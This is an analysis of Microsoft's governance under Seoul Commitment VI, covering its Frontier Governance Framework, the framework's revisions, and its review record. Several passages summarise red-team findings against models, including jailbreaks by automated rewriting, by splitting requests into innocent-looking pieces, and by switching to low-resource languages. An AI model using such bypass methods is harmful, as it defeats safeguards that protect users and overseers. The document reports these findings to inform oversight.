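# Microsoft's Seoul commitment on internal accountability and governance, and how it was graded

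## What does the Seoul commitment on internal accountability ask of a company?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises that a group of AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Microsoft was among the first sixteen to sign. Commitment VI covers who inside a company is responsible for safety, what rules they work under, and what staff and money they have. Microsoft has since published its Frontier Governance Framework, a policy for severe risks from its most capable models, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has graded the company on a public scorecard called the Seoul Tracker.

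### The summit and the eight promises

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit, mostly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies. Nine are American (Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), two are South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and the other three are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

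Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises. The law firm Freshfields noted within days, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), that some observers had criticised the promises as only voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, though the public can do this only if it can see what the companies do.

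Each company made one promise that was easy to check, which was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document on how the company will manage severe risks from its models, usually help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. Twelve of the twenty companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as not having kept the commitment. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts only six companies as having no framework and notes separately that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance.

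The promises fall under three "outcomes" and cover only frontier models, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The table paraphrases the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Outcome | Commitment | What the company promises |
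|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release |
| | II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and check how close each model comes |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply mitigations |
| | IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to not building or releasing it |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
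| 2. Accountability | VI | Keep I to V, with the governance, roles and resources that this takes |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Be open about how it carries out I to VI, within limits |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its risks and its adherence |

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A mitigation is anything that lowers the risk a model poses, such as training it to refuse or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and deployment means putting the model into use. Governance determines who reads the test results and who may withhold approval. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) treats governance as one of the three core areas of a safety framework,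 alongside risk assessment and mitigation.

### Commitment VI, clause by clause

Under Commitment VI, a company agrees to adhere to commitments I to V. This includes developing and continuously reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", assigning roles and responsibilities, and providing sufficient resources.

Each of these leaves evidence, most of which stays inside the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list 24 kinds of evidence that an outside reviewer might use and rate how confidential each one is. The only two public kinds are what the company publishes and ordinary access to its models. They rate organisation charts and process documents as low in confidentiality, board minutes and staff interviews as medium, and system logs and internal message threads as high. Even evidence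 rated low is available only if the company agrees to share it.

The signatories did not define the term "governance framework". In ordinary corporate use it means the set of rules on who decides, who checks the decision and who answers for it. It differs from the safety framework, which covers risks, tests and thresholds, though companies often put both in one document. If a company publishes its governance framework, anyone can check this clause, because the document proves that the framework exists. Commitment VI does not require publication. Commitment VII does, but it lets a company withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies have had little trouble with this clause, since METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve published frameworks.

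Continuous review is harder for outsiders to verify. The evidence would be dated versions, a log of changes, and minutes of meetings about whether the rules still worked. Outsiders see only the reviews that lead to a new public version, so they cannot distinguish a careful review that changed nothing from no review at all. The signatories promised in the preamble to explain publicly why their approaches change, and some have done this badly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions and found that Google DeepMind had named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework and replaced them in version 3.0 with an "appropriate governance function". The company had reviewed its framework, as VI requires, but the new version gave outsiders less information about its governance.

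A list of posts and their powers would be a start on roles and responsibilities. Companies can easily publish job titles, and many do, but it matters more whether the holder of a post makes the decision or only advises on it. Risk managers call the people who decide and run things the first line, and those who advise and challenge them the second line. Internal audit is separate from both and checks that the procedures work as intended. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first or second line, even though Anthropic describes that post more fully than any other company describes an equivalent. To learn whether a role-holder has ever used the power to refuse, a reviewer would need approval emails, request tickets and interviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning such vague duties into yes-or-no checks. One check in their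 mock example is whether two team members have the job of monitoring a model's safety case, the structured argument that its risk is acceptable. Only someone inside the company could do the same for commitment VI.

The company must also assign sufficient resources "to do so", meaning to keep commitments I to V. Nobody can judge whether the resources are sufficient without knowing how much work those commitments take at that company. The evidence would be headcount, budget, computing power set aside for testing, and the number of weeks between finishing a model and launching it, but nothing in VI obliges a company to release these figures. Anthropic's 2025 policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for the "allocation of sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount. Outsiders have less chance of checking the resources clause than any other. Staff would know whether the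 resources were sufficient, but Homewood and colleagues warn that employees often censor themselves in front of reviewers, because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success.

### A written policy and its practice

A company's practices can therefore be better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve safety frameworks purely on their text, acknowledge that their scores are too low for companies whose practices are better than their documents and too high for those whose practices are worse. They add that outsiders cannot tell which companies are which without independent auditing.

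Outsiders can spot a broken commitment more easily than they can confirm that a company kept one. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Anyone could see that the card was missing. But if xAI had published one, readers still would not have known who inside the company studied the results before launch, or whether that person could have stopped the release.

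People inside a company may not know whether it follows its own framework either. Homewood and colleagues point out that directors, senior managers and staff on other projects also depend on the word of the people who run the framework. They propose compliance reviews, in which an independent party checks whether the company follows its framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is any good. When they wrote, in May 2025, two companies, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

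Where no such review exists, assessors rely on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies this way on an earlier set of promises, from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3 per cent. A company can score low on this kind of test because it broke a promise or because it did not disclose what it had done, and the paper concludes that companies should volunteer evidence of how they keep their promises that others can verify. Under the Seoul text, a failure to disclose is primarily a breach of Commitment VII. A company that governs itself well in private has kept VI and probably broken VII, so an assessor who marks it down on VI for lack of evidence is measuring its openness rather than its governance.

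### Two companies that both comply

VI sets no minimum for independence, staffing or the involvement of the board of directors. Two invented companies show how much room that leaves.

Alder has a five-member release committee made up of the heads of safety, security, research and legal affairs, and one member from outside the company. Alder releases a frontier model only if at least four members vote for it. The chief executive cannot overrule a refusal, and the board receives the minutes. At Birch, the testing team sends a memo to a senior vice president, who also runs the product division. This executive or a deputy then decides whether to approve the release. The executive and the testing team review the procedure once a year.

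Alder and Birch both have a governance framework, review it, and have assigned roles and staff. If they also do what commitments I to V require, both have kept commitment VI. But they differ in who decides what to do if a test two days before a launch puts the model close to a threshold. At Alder, anyone who wants to go ahead has to persuade four people, most of whom have no launch target to meet, while at Birch the decision belongs to the person with the launch target.

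Birch's arrangement makes clear who is accountable by naming one person, whereas five people can each assume that another has read the annex. A cautious executive may well also refuse more often than a tired committee. But Birch's safety depends heavily on who holds the job, and nobody outside the company can observe that.

Real companies differ about as much. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a four-member Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees all its frontier models. The members are its top lawyer, its head of technology risk and the two officials who run its responsible AI work. METR quotes no express power for the board to block a release. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe. On risk governance, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies between 7 per cent (Cohere) and 49 per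 cent (Anthropic), with a median of 20 and G42 at 38. Their standard comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they call it aspirational, so the low scores matter less than the spread. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework. Ten of the twelve companies did fairly well on having a procedure for go or no-go decisions, but the median score for having a management committee dedicated to risk was zero.

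The commitment could have been firmer and still allowed for the fact that one organisation chart will not suit both Samsung and a start-up, which is the obvious defence of its loose wording. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, managed this a year later. Companies that sign the code undertake to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. They spread these across levels from the board, or a similar independent body, down to operational teams, in whatever way fits their structure. The code's rules on updates, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, also require every new version of a framework to have a changelog explaining how and why it changed. California's law on frontier AI, SB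 53, is nearly as bare as VI on governance, since it requires only that a large developer describe its "internal governance practices", but it provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework.

### What "adhere" adds

The governance clauses are therefore easy to satisfy. The main verb is much harder to satisfy, because a company that breaks any of the first five commitments also breaks VI. If Alder never sets thresholds, it fails II, and its excellent committee has nothing to apply, so it fails VI too. Doubts about the individual commitments also accumulate. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a company kept each of the five, and who treats them as independent, should be only 59 per cent confident that it kept them all.

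IV also provides the closest thing to a minimum standard for VI. Under IV, a company promises not to release a model whose risks it cannot bring below the threshold, and it cannot reliably keep that promise unless someone has the authority to hold the model back. But Birch meets this standard, since its one executive can refuse a release.

The dependence on I to V has a weak point because the companies decide most of the content themselves. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", then judges whether a model has crossed them and whether the residual risk is acceptable. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not agree that anyone else would assess it. A company can therefore set very generous thresholds and adhere to them perfectly. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method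 would not catch this, because a company scores higher for having a threshold, even one set too high.

Anyone who grades Commitment VI therefore has to choose how much to count. A grader could count only the governance arrangements, in which case a published document with named roles meets most of the requirement. If the grade also covers every test, threshold and release decision under Commitments I to V, a company could have exemplary governance on paper and still fail.

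## What internal governance does Microsoft point to?

Microsoft's main written answer to the Seoul commitments is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a fourteen-page policy first published in February 2025. Microsoft traces the policy's "genesis" to the promises it made in Seoul. The framework covers three dangerous abilities, which Microsoft calls tracked capabilities: helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. In a one-page chapter on governance, Microsoft explains who decides whether to release a model, who oversees that decision and how the company revises the rules.

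### From a test result to a release

Suppose Microsoft is training a model called Rowan, which turns out to be very good at writing and breaking software. Under the 2025 version, staff begin with a "leading indicator assessment", a set of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, tool use and advanced software engineering, to identify the few models that need closer inspection. They have to run these tests on Rowan because its developers are aiming for frontier performance. They would also have to run them if Rowan's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had used more than 10^26 computing operations. Rowan scores far above any existing model in software engineering, so staff move on to a "deeper capability assessment".

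The testers now try to get as much out of Rowan as a real attacker could. They train it further on hacking tasks, connect it to tools and refine their prompts. Then they rate it low, medium, high or critical. For cyberattacks, a model is rated low if it only helps people gather public information about threats. It is medium if it helps someone with little skill by partly automating target selection and planning for simple attacks, such as phishing. It is high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a person of low to medium skill in mounting highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of previously unknown flaws. It is critical if it would help a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or help experts break into hardened targets. Rowan's testers find that a junior programmer can use it to build a working attack on the software that runs a power station, and they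 rate it high.

Microsoft doesn't define "meaningful uplift" with a number, so the rating is a judgement. The testers also consider what Rowan adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. If one of those tools gives the junior programmer the same help, Rowan's rating may come down. This is defensible because holding Rowan back would not keep the ability from anyone. But it also means that a careless release by one company can make another company's later model look safer.

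If Rowan were rated medium, Microsoft could release it under its ordinary AI rules. Because Rowan is rated high, Microsoft must protect its weights against insiders and most cybercrime groups by encrypting them, restricting access and, for instance, hiring people to attempt a theft. The developers also train Rowan to refuse requests for attack code, set up monitoring for abuse and plan to release it first to a small group of trusted customers. The testers then rate it again. Suppose the rating is still high because the testers can get the attack code by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces. The developers add further safeguards, and Rowan is rated medium on the next attempt. If nothing had worked, Microsoft's own rule would have required it to pause development and deployment until better mitigations existed.

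Rowan's test results now go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program", or to their delegates, with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to make a case in three parts:

1. The mitigations have brought the model down to low or medium risk.
2. Its marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk.
3. The mitigations and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

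All three must hold, so Rowan's commercial value could not make up for a rating that was still high. The officers or their delegates make the final decision and must also judge whether the people behind the recommendation made a "good faith attempt" to discover everything the model can do. For Rowan, they might ask how long the testers spent trying to get around its refusals. If they approve the release, Microsoft promises to publish information on Rowan's capabilities, evaluations and risk rating, leaving out details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive.

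This is closer to Birch, the invented company where one executive or a deputy decides, than to Alder with its voting committee. Microsoft does not name the Executive Officers, say how many there are, limit whom they may choose as delegates, or say who writes the recommendation. Unlike Birch's executive, who runs the product division, Microsoft's officers run the AI governance programme, but how much that helps depends on what else they run. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) names Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, as the heads of the Responsible AI Council, the committee of senior executives that oversees the programme every quarter. They are the obvious candidates for the Executive Officers, though this is a guess. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so if he is one of the officers, the separation between building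 models and approving them is incomplete.

### Oversight of the decision

The framework comes under Microsoft's general corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". Microsoft gives no further detail there, such as how often auditors review the framework or whether the board hears about a model like Rowan before launch. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes regular reports to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which also gives guidance. Those reports cover the whole responsible AI programme, of which frontier models are a small part.

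Employees can report concerns about the framework or how colleagues apply it, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. This reporting channel matters because the officers see only the documents that reach them. An engineer who thought Rowan's second rating was too generous could report that without going through the people who wrote the recommendation.

In the 2025 version of its rules, Microsoft promised "an explicit discussion" of possible improvements every six months. The Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews any change before the company adopts it. Microsoft uses the word "reviewed", so it is unclear whether she can veto a change or only comment on it.

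### The Office, the Standard and the Board

People who credit Microsoft with keeping Commitment VI usually point to three other arrangements: the Office of Responsible AI, the Responsible AI Standard and the Deployment Safety Board. Neither version of the framework mentions any of them. Microsoft refers there only to its "broader AI governance program", and describes what that program contains in other publications.

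The Office of Responsible AI sets the company's AI rules. According to Microsoft, it decides which new policies to develop, leads the drafting, and defines the roles and responsibilities of the responsible AI staff across the company's divisions. That last task is close to the one described in Commitment VI. The Office also has some power over products. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, explains that the Office defines "restricted uses" of AI and places specific limits on them, and that teams must notify the Office of "sensitive uses". A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. The Office reviews these uses and often adds requirements that go beyond the company's general rules.

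Microsoft's count of these reviews begins in 2019. The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they can call on a panel of experts from elsewhere in the company. The Office is still active, and in 2025 it launched a programme to give early guidance on abilities that no formal policy covers yet, such as AI agents' ability to operate a computer. But Microsoft gives the final decision on a frontier model to the Executive Officers. They could delegate it to someone in the Office, but Microsoft does not say whether they have.

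The Office's reviewers work from the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 to turn its six AI principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability) into requirements for product teams. It revised the Standard and published the text in 2022, then added requirements for generative AI in 2023. The Standard has long required an impact assessment, in which a team describes what its system is for and whom it could harm.

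By 2026 Microsoft had rebuilt the Standard, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. Microsoft says the new version has a Developer Chapter for the AI it builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it uses. The Developer Chapter has separate categories for models, platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. Some requirements apply to a whole category, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft can therefore change the rules for agents without rewriting the rest.

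The redesign also connects the Standard to the Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft says that a team following the Standard's requirements for models will arrive at "the same expectations" as the framework sets. Rowan's developers would then meet the framework's demands through their ordinary compliance work, and would be less likely to overlook them. The Standard's force depends on the people who check compliance and on whether they can delay a launch.

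Of the three, the Deployment Safety Board was the closest to a release committee for frontier models, but the least is known about it. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the Bletchley Park summit. Microsoft and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021, and they jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold went to the joint board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff gave the board detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and the reviewers also looked for undiscovered capabilities. By late 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. After the board reviewed a model, Microsoft ran a separate safety review of each product that used it.

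The paper does not list the board's members. It describes the board's work as "review" but does not explain how the board reached decisions or what happened if the two companies disagreed. It is unclear whether the board still exists. In its 2025 report, Microsoft described a "deployment safety" process for generative AI, in which responsible AI experts from across the company advise teams before release, but this process is internal to Microsoft and much broader than the joint board.

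Even if the board is still meeting, it may have little to do with the framework. The board dealt with frontier models when Microsoft got them from OpenAI, whereas the framework mainly covers models Microsoft develops itself. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sold unaltered could come before the board without going through the chain that Rowan did.

No known statement from Microsoft presents the Office, the Standard and the Board as its way of keeping Commitment VI. Microsoft comes closest in its 2025 transparency report, in a passage where it calls the Standard the "bedrock" of its governance work, lists the framework among its newer policies, traces the framework to Seoul, and describes the Office's part in making policy. This places the Office and the Standard in the same programme as a document that came out of Seoul, but Microsoft does not say that either one fulfils a particular commitment.

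Press coverage at the time of the summit doesn't fill the gap. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants* (2024) quotes Brad Smith welcoming the commitments in general terms. The article gives the Standard as an example of the internal rules that signatories already had, but under the heading of risk management, not accountability. (It also dates the Standard to 2016, the year Microsoft first drafted its AI principles.) All three arrangements are older than the Seoul summit. They can still count, since a company can keep a promise with rules and staff it already has, but others seem to have chosen to count them.

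### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft issued a revised *Frontier Governance Framework* a year after the first version. The path from recommendation to decision is almost word for word the same, with the same unnamed officers and delegates. Most of the changes relevant to accountability concern which models Microsoft checks and how often.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect on the promise |
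|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
| Repeat of the deeper capability assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to a deployed model's risk profile | Mostly looser |
| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days of adoption, if material | Tighter |
| Models in scope | Those that Microsoft expects to be at the frontier, or above 10^26 operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, plus heavily fine-tuned models | Mixed |

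In a short change log, Microsoft presents the revision as a one-year update after the EU finished its code of practice and California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. It says it changed the timetable for updates to match "regulatory obligations" and the scope to match the regulations. For the repeat assessments, it cites "emerging industry standards" without naming any. The log has no separate entry for the 30-day deadline, which presumably belongs with the regulatory changes.

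The longer interval between reviews weakens the promise. Commitment VI includes "continuously reviewing" governance frameworks, and twice a year was already a generous reading of "continuously". Microsoft can reply that regulators expect a yearly review and that "at least" leaves room for more. But the purpose of a voluntary commitment is to promise more than the law requires, and Microsoft has lowered this promise to the legal level.

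The new rule on repeat assessments is harder to judge. It is better than the old one if Microsoft releases Rowan in March and lets customers fine-tune it in April, which could undo some of its training to refuse. The new rule calls for another assessment because of the April change, while the old rule would have let testers wait until September. But if Rowan stays the same and hackers learn over the summer to combine it with new tools, the new rule may not require the September assessment that the old rule guaranteed. Both of Microsoft's examples of a material change involve fine-tuning, and Microsoft decides what else counts.

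Microsoft still runs the simpler leading indicator tests at least every six months, and has added another round after post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour. These tests are a partial safeguard, because a model that shows "frontier capabilities" on them must undergo the deeper assessment. The 2025 version defined "frontier capabilities" as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The 2026 version keeps the term but drops the definition, which leaves Microsoft more room to decide that a model doesn't qualify.

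Microsoft previously had to publish changes to its rules only "where appropriate". It now has a deadline for publishing every material revision, which gives outsiders something to check. However, Microsoft still judges which revisions are material, and staff can work under revised rules for up to a month before the public sees them.

The framework's scope now depends on definitions in the EU's AI Act and in California's and New York's laws. Microsoft cannot rewrite those laws, so it has less freedom to decide that an awkward model falls outside the framework. The new version also covers another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But Microsoft used to test any model it expected to have frontier capabilities, regardless of legal definitions. An unusually capable model that doesn't meet those definitions would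 have been covered in 2025 and might not be now.

Some of the other revisions strengthen accountability. Internal experts who are independent of the team developing the model now decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. Microsoft has also added loss of human control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, but it has set no risk levels for either and says it is still researching how to test for them. Until it sets those levels, nobody can rate a model high on manipulation, and the Executive Officers have no threshold to apply.

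In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft writes that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, Microsoft has changed its written promise but not its practice. It may still discuss the framework every six months, which is more than it now promises, or it may never have done so more than once a year. The change log has entries for February 2025 and February 2026 and none in between, which fits either possibility.

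## What is known of how these arrangements work in practice?

Microsoft's annual transparency reports include case studies of particular products and figures on how many AI products its staff review before release, but the company discloses little about the outcomes of those reviews. The documents it issues with its own models can be used to check how it applies the Frontier Governance Framework. Press reports describe a test that went ahead without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

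### The number of reviews

Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Sensitive Use reviews are the Office of Responsible AI's checks on high-impact systems, such as software that helps decide which patients get care first. In the more routine generative AI reviews, an employee answers a few factual questions about the product, software selects the requirements that apply, and experts from around the company advise the team. Some of these reviews cover changes to existing products, such as a switch to a newer model.

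The two totals probably overlap. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send a user's emails and arrange meetings, went through a Sensitive Use review, and as a generative AI product it would normally need the routine review too.

The workload has grown quickly. Microsoft counted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, and the latest figure is almost twice as high, though neither total covers the first half of 2025. For Sensitive Uses, the chapter on releases in the 2025 report gives no total for 2024, only that 77 per cent of the cases involved generative AI. But Microsoft has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019. About 1,450 of those came in the six years or so before July 2025, or roughly 240 a year. The latest year's 450 is nearly double that average.

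Microsoft may not have finished all 450 of these reviews. It also describes them as cases that teams submitted, and a team can submit a case and then drop the product.

The counts are good evidence that the review system exists and that product teams use it, since nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day. But they are poor evidence of how strict the reviews are. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, could both report 450 reviews even if Alder's reviewers had sent back a hundred products and Birch's had approved everything the same afternoon. A rising total is also ambiguous, because Microsoft may be catching more risky products or making more products overall.

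Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group of specialists who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if each operation covered a different product, that is only about 4 per cent of a year's generative AI reviews. The other products relied on tests by their own teams, automated measurements or outside firms. This is reasonable if most of the reviews were for small changes to existing features, but Microsoft doesn't give a breakdown.

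### What the reviewers decide

Microsoft's case studies show that reviews change products. One example is Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements, the developers left the tool off by default and required a radiologist to sign off each draft before it could enter a patient's record. The developers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator Microsoft launched in 2025, made its filters more sensitive to pictures of children, although they knew this would block some harmless images.

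Microsoft chose these examples, and it released all of the products in them. In the chapters on releases in both reports, it doesn't say how many releases it refused, withdrew or delayed, or who can refuse one. For its image models, it refers to "assessment teams" that review the results at each release checkpoint. For Phi, a family of small language models, it describes experts working with the developers "to determine when the models were sufficiently safe for release". That sounds like a joint decision, but the description doesn't specify who decides if the experts and developers disagree.

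A count of refusals would help, but people could easily misread it. A team that gets advice early may redesign or abandon a risky product before anyone has to refuse it, so a good review system could have very few refusals. Counts of how often reviewers demanded a significant change, and how often a launch date moved as a result, would be more informative.

Microsoft does disclose a flaw that outside researchers found after release. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the logs that customers rely on for audits. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the flaw.

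### Microsoft's own models as a test

The framework contains one promise that outsiders ought to be able to check, which is to publish a model's risk classification when the model goes through the approval process. Microsoft does not promise to name the people who approved the release.

The obvious test case is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. Selected customers got access in June 2026 and the public in August. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the safety testing in some detail. The division's red teamers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios over fifteen rounds. Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately. They found that it was vulnerable to an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies, and that it would answer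 harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba and Burmese after refusing them in English. The developers trained the model against both weaknesses.

This is good evidence that independent testers at Microsoft can get a model changed before release. Some risk remained, as it does with every such model. In Microsoft AI's published comparison, attacks that adapt to the model's answers succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time against its model and 26.4 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The safety chapters do not identify who decided that this level of risk was acceptable.

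Those chapters also contain no rating of low, medium, high or critical. The framework's ratings depend on structured tests of dangerous capabilities, which Microsoft AI says were "out of scope for this release".

Three shorter documents don't give a rating or name an approver either. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety results and leaves six fields blank, including the acceptable use policy. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the launch announcement, explains how the developers balanced safety against needless refusals. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the entry in the company's online model catalogue, lists unsuitable uses, such as serving as the sole basis for medical or legal decisions. The entry refers to a numbered section that isn't on the page, so its text may come from a fuller model card.

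The missing rating is not necessarily a broken promise, because the framework may not cover this model. Since February 2026 its scope has depended mainly on frontier AI laws, which use the amount of computing power spent on training as a threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters, and Microsoft AI trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning:

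6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the laws in California and New York start at 10^26. Reinforcement learning counts toward the total, but it would take the model over the EU's threshold only if it used more than two-fifths as much computing power as all the earlier training. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

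The 2025 version of the framework might have applied to MAI-Thinking-1 on capability alone, since it covered any model that Microsoft expected to perform at the frontier. Microsoft AI describes the model as "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a demanding test of software engineering, an ability the framework treats as an early warning. But Microsoft AI also presents it as strong for its size, and human raters preferred Opus 4.6 overall, by 52 per cent to 43, so Microsoft could reasonably have judged that the model was not at the frontier. A line in the model card saying that the framework did not apply, or giving the rating if it did, would have settled the question.

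The testing of a smaller model was much closer to what the framework describes. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) is the card for this model, which finds and repairs software flaws and was released to approved customers in July 2026. The testers began with what they call leading indicators of cyber capability, such as writing malware and building complete exploits. The framework's own leading indicators are more general abilities, but Microsoft has said it wants to move towards direct tests like these. The testers then ran automated attacks that drew on more than a million conversations, and security experts tried to draw out everything the model could do. An independent third party also tested the model and reported no findings of critical severity, a term that refers to how serious a flaw is, not to the framework's critical risk level.

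Microsoft gives no framework rating in this card and names no approver, though readers can try to work out a rating from the published test results. The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, which suggests the rating would not be high. But it scored 0.314 on CVEBench, where AI agents attack real flaws in web applications, so it has some offensive ability. It also helped MDASH, a Microsoft scanning system that combines several models, raise its score on a test of vulnerability analysis from 88.4 to 95.95 per cent. Microsoft may not have had to give a rating, since the model has only 5 billion active parameters and probably falls well below the legal thresholds.

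Microsoft did publish a conclusion that MAI-Image-2, the 2026 successor to MAI-Image-1, was low risk, but the assessment concerned harmful pictures, not weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy.

### The test in India

The Deployment Safety Board's public record includes one serious lapse, from 2022, well before the Seoul summit. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first.

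Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially denied that the test used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. OpenAI responded to the article by defending its safety record in general terms. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that a member of OpenAI's own board of directors had learned of the test from an employee.

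The test took place before Microsoft made its commitments in May 2024, so it cannot have breached them. But it counts against the reliability of the joint board, which was supposed to review such models before their first release. Microsoft's later statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 can still be true, because the board could have reviewed it after the test. A record that a review took place is therefore weaker evidence than a record of when it took place.

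The lapse was also four years ago, in a small trial, and Microsoft has since written a new framework for its own models. That framework may have a similar gap, because Microsoft requires approval before "deployment" but does not define the word. It is unclear whether a limited trial on real users would need the Executive Officers' consent. Microsoft says its review process in 2024 covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. It describes the process as its own and does not mention the joint board there.

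### Staff, auditors and directors

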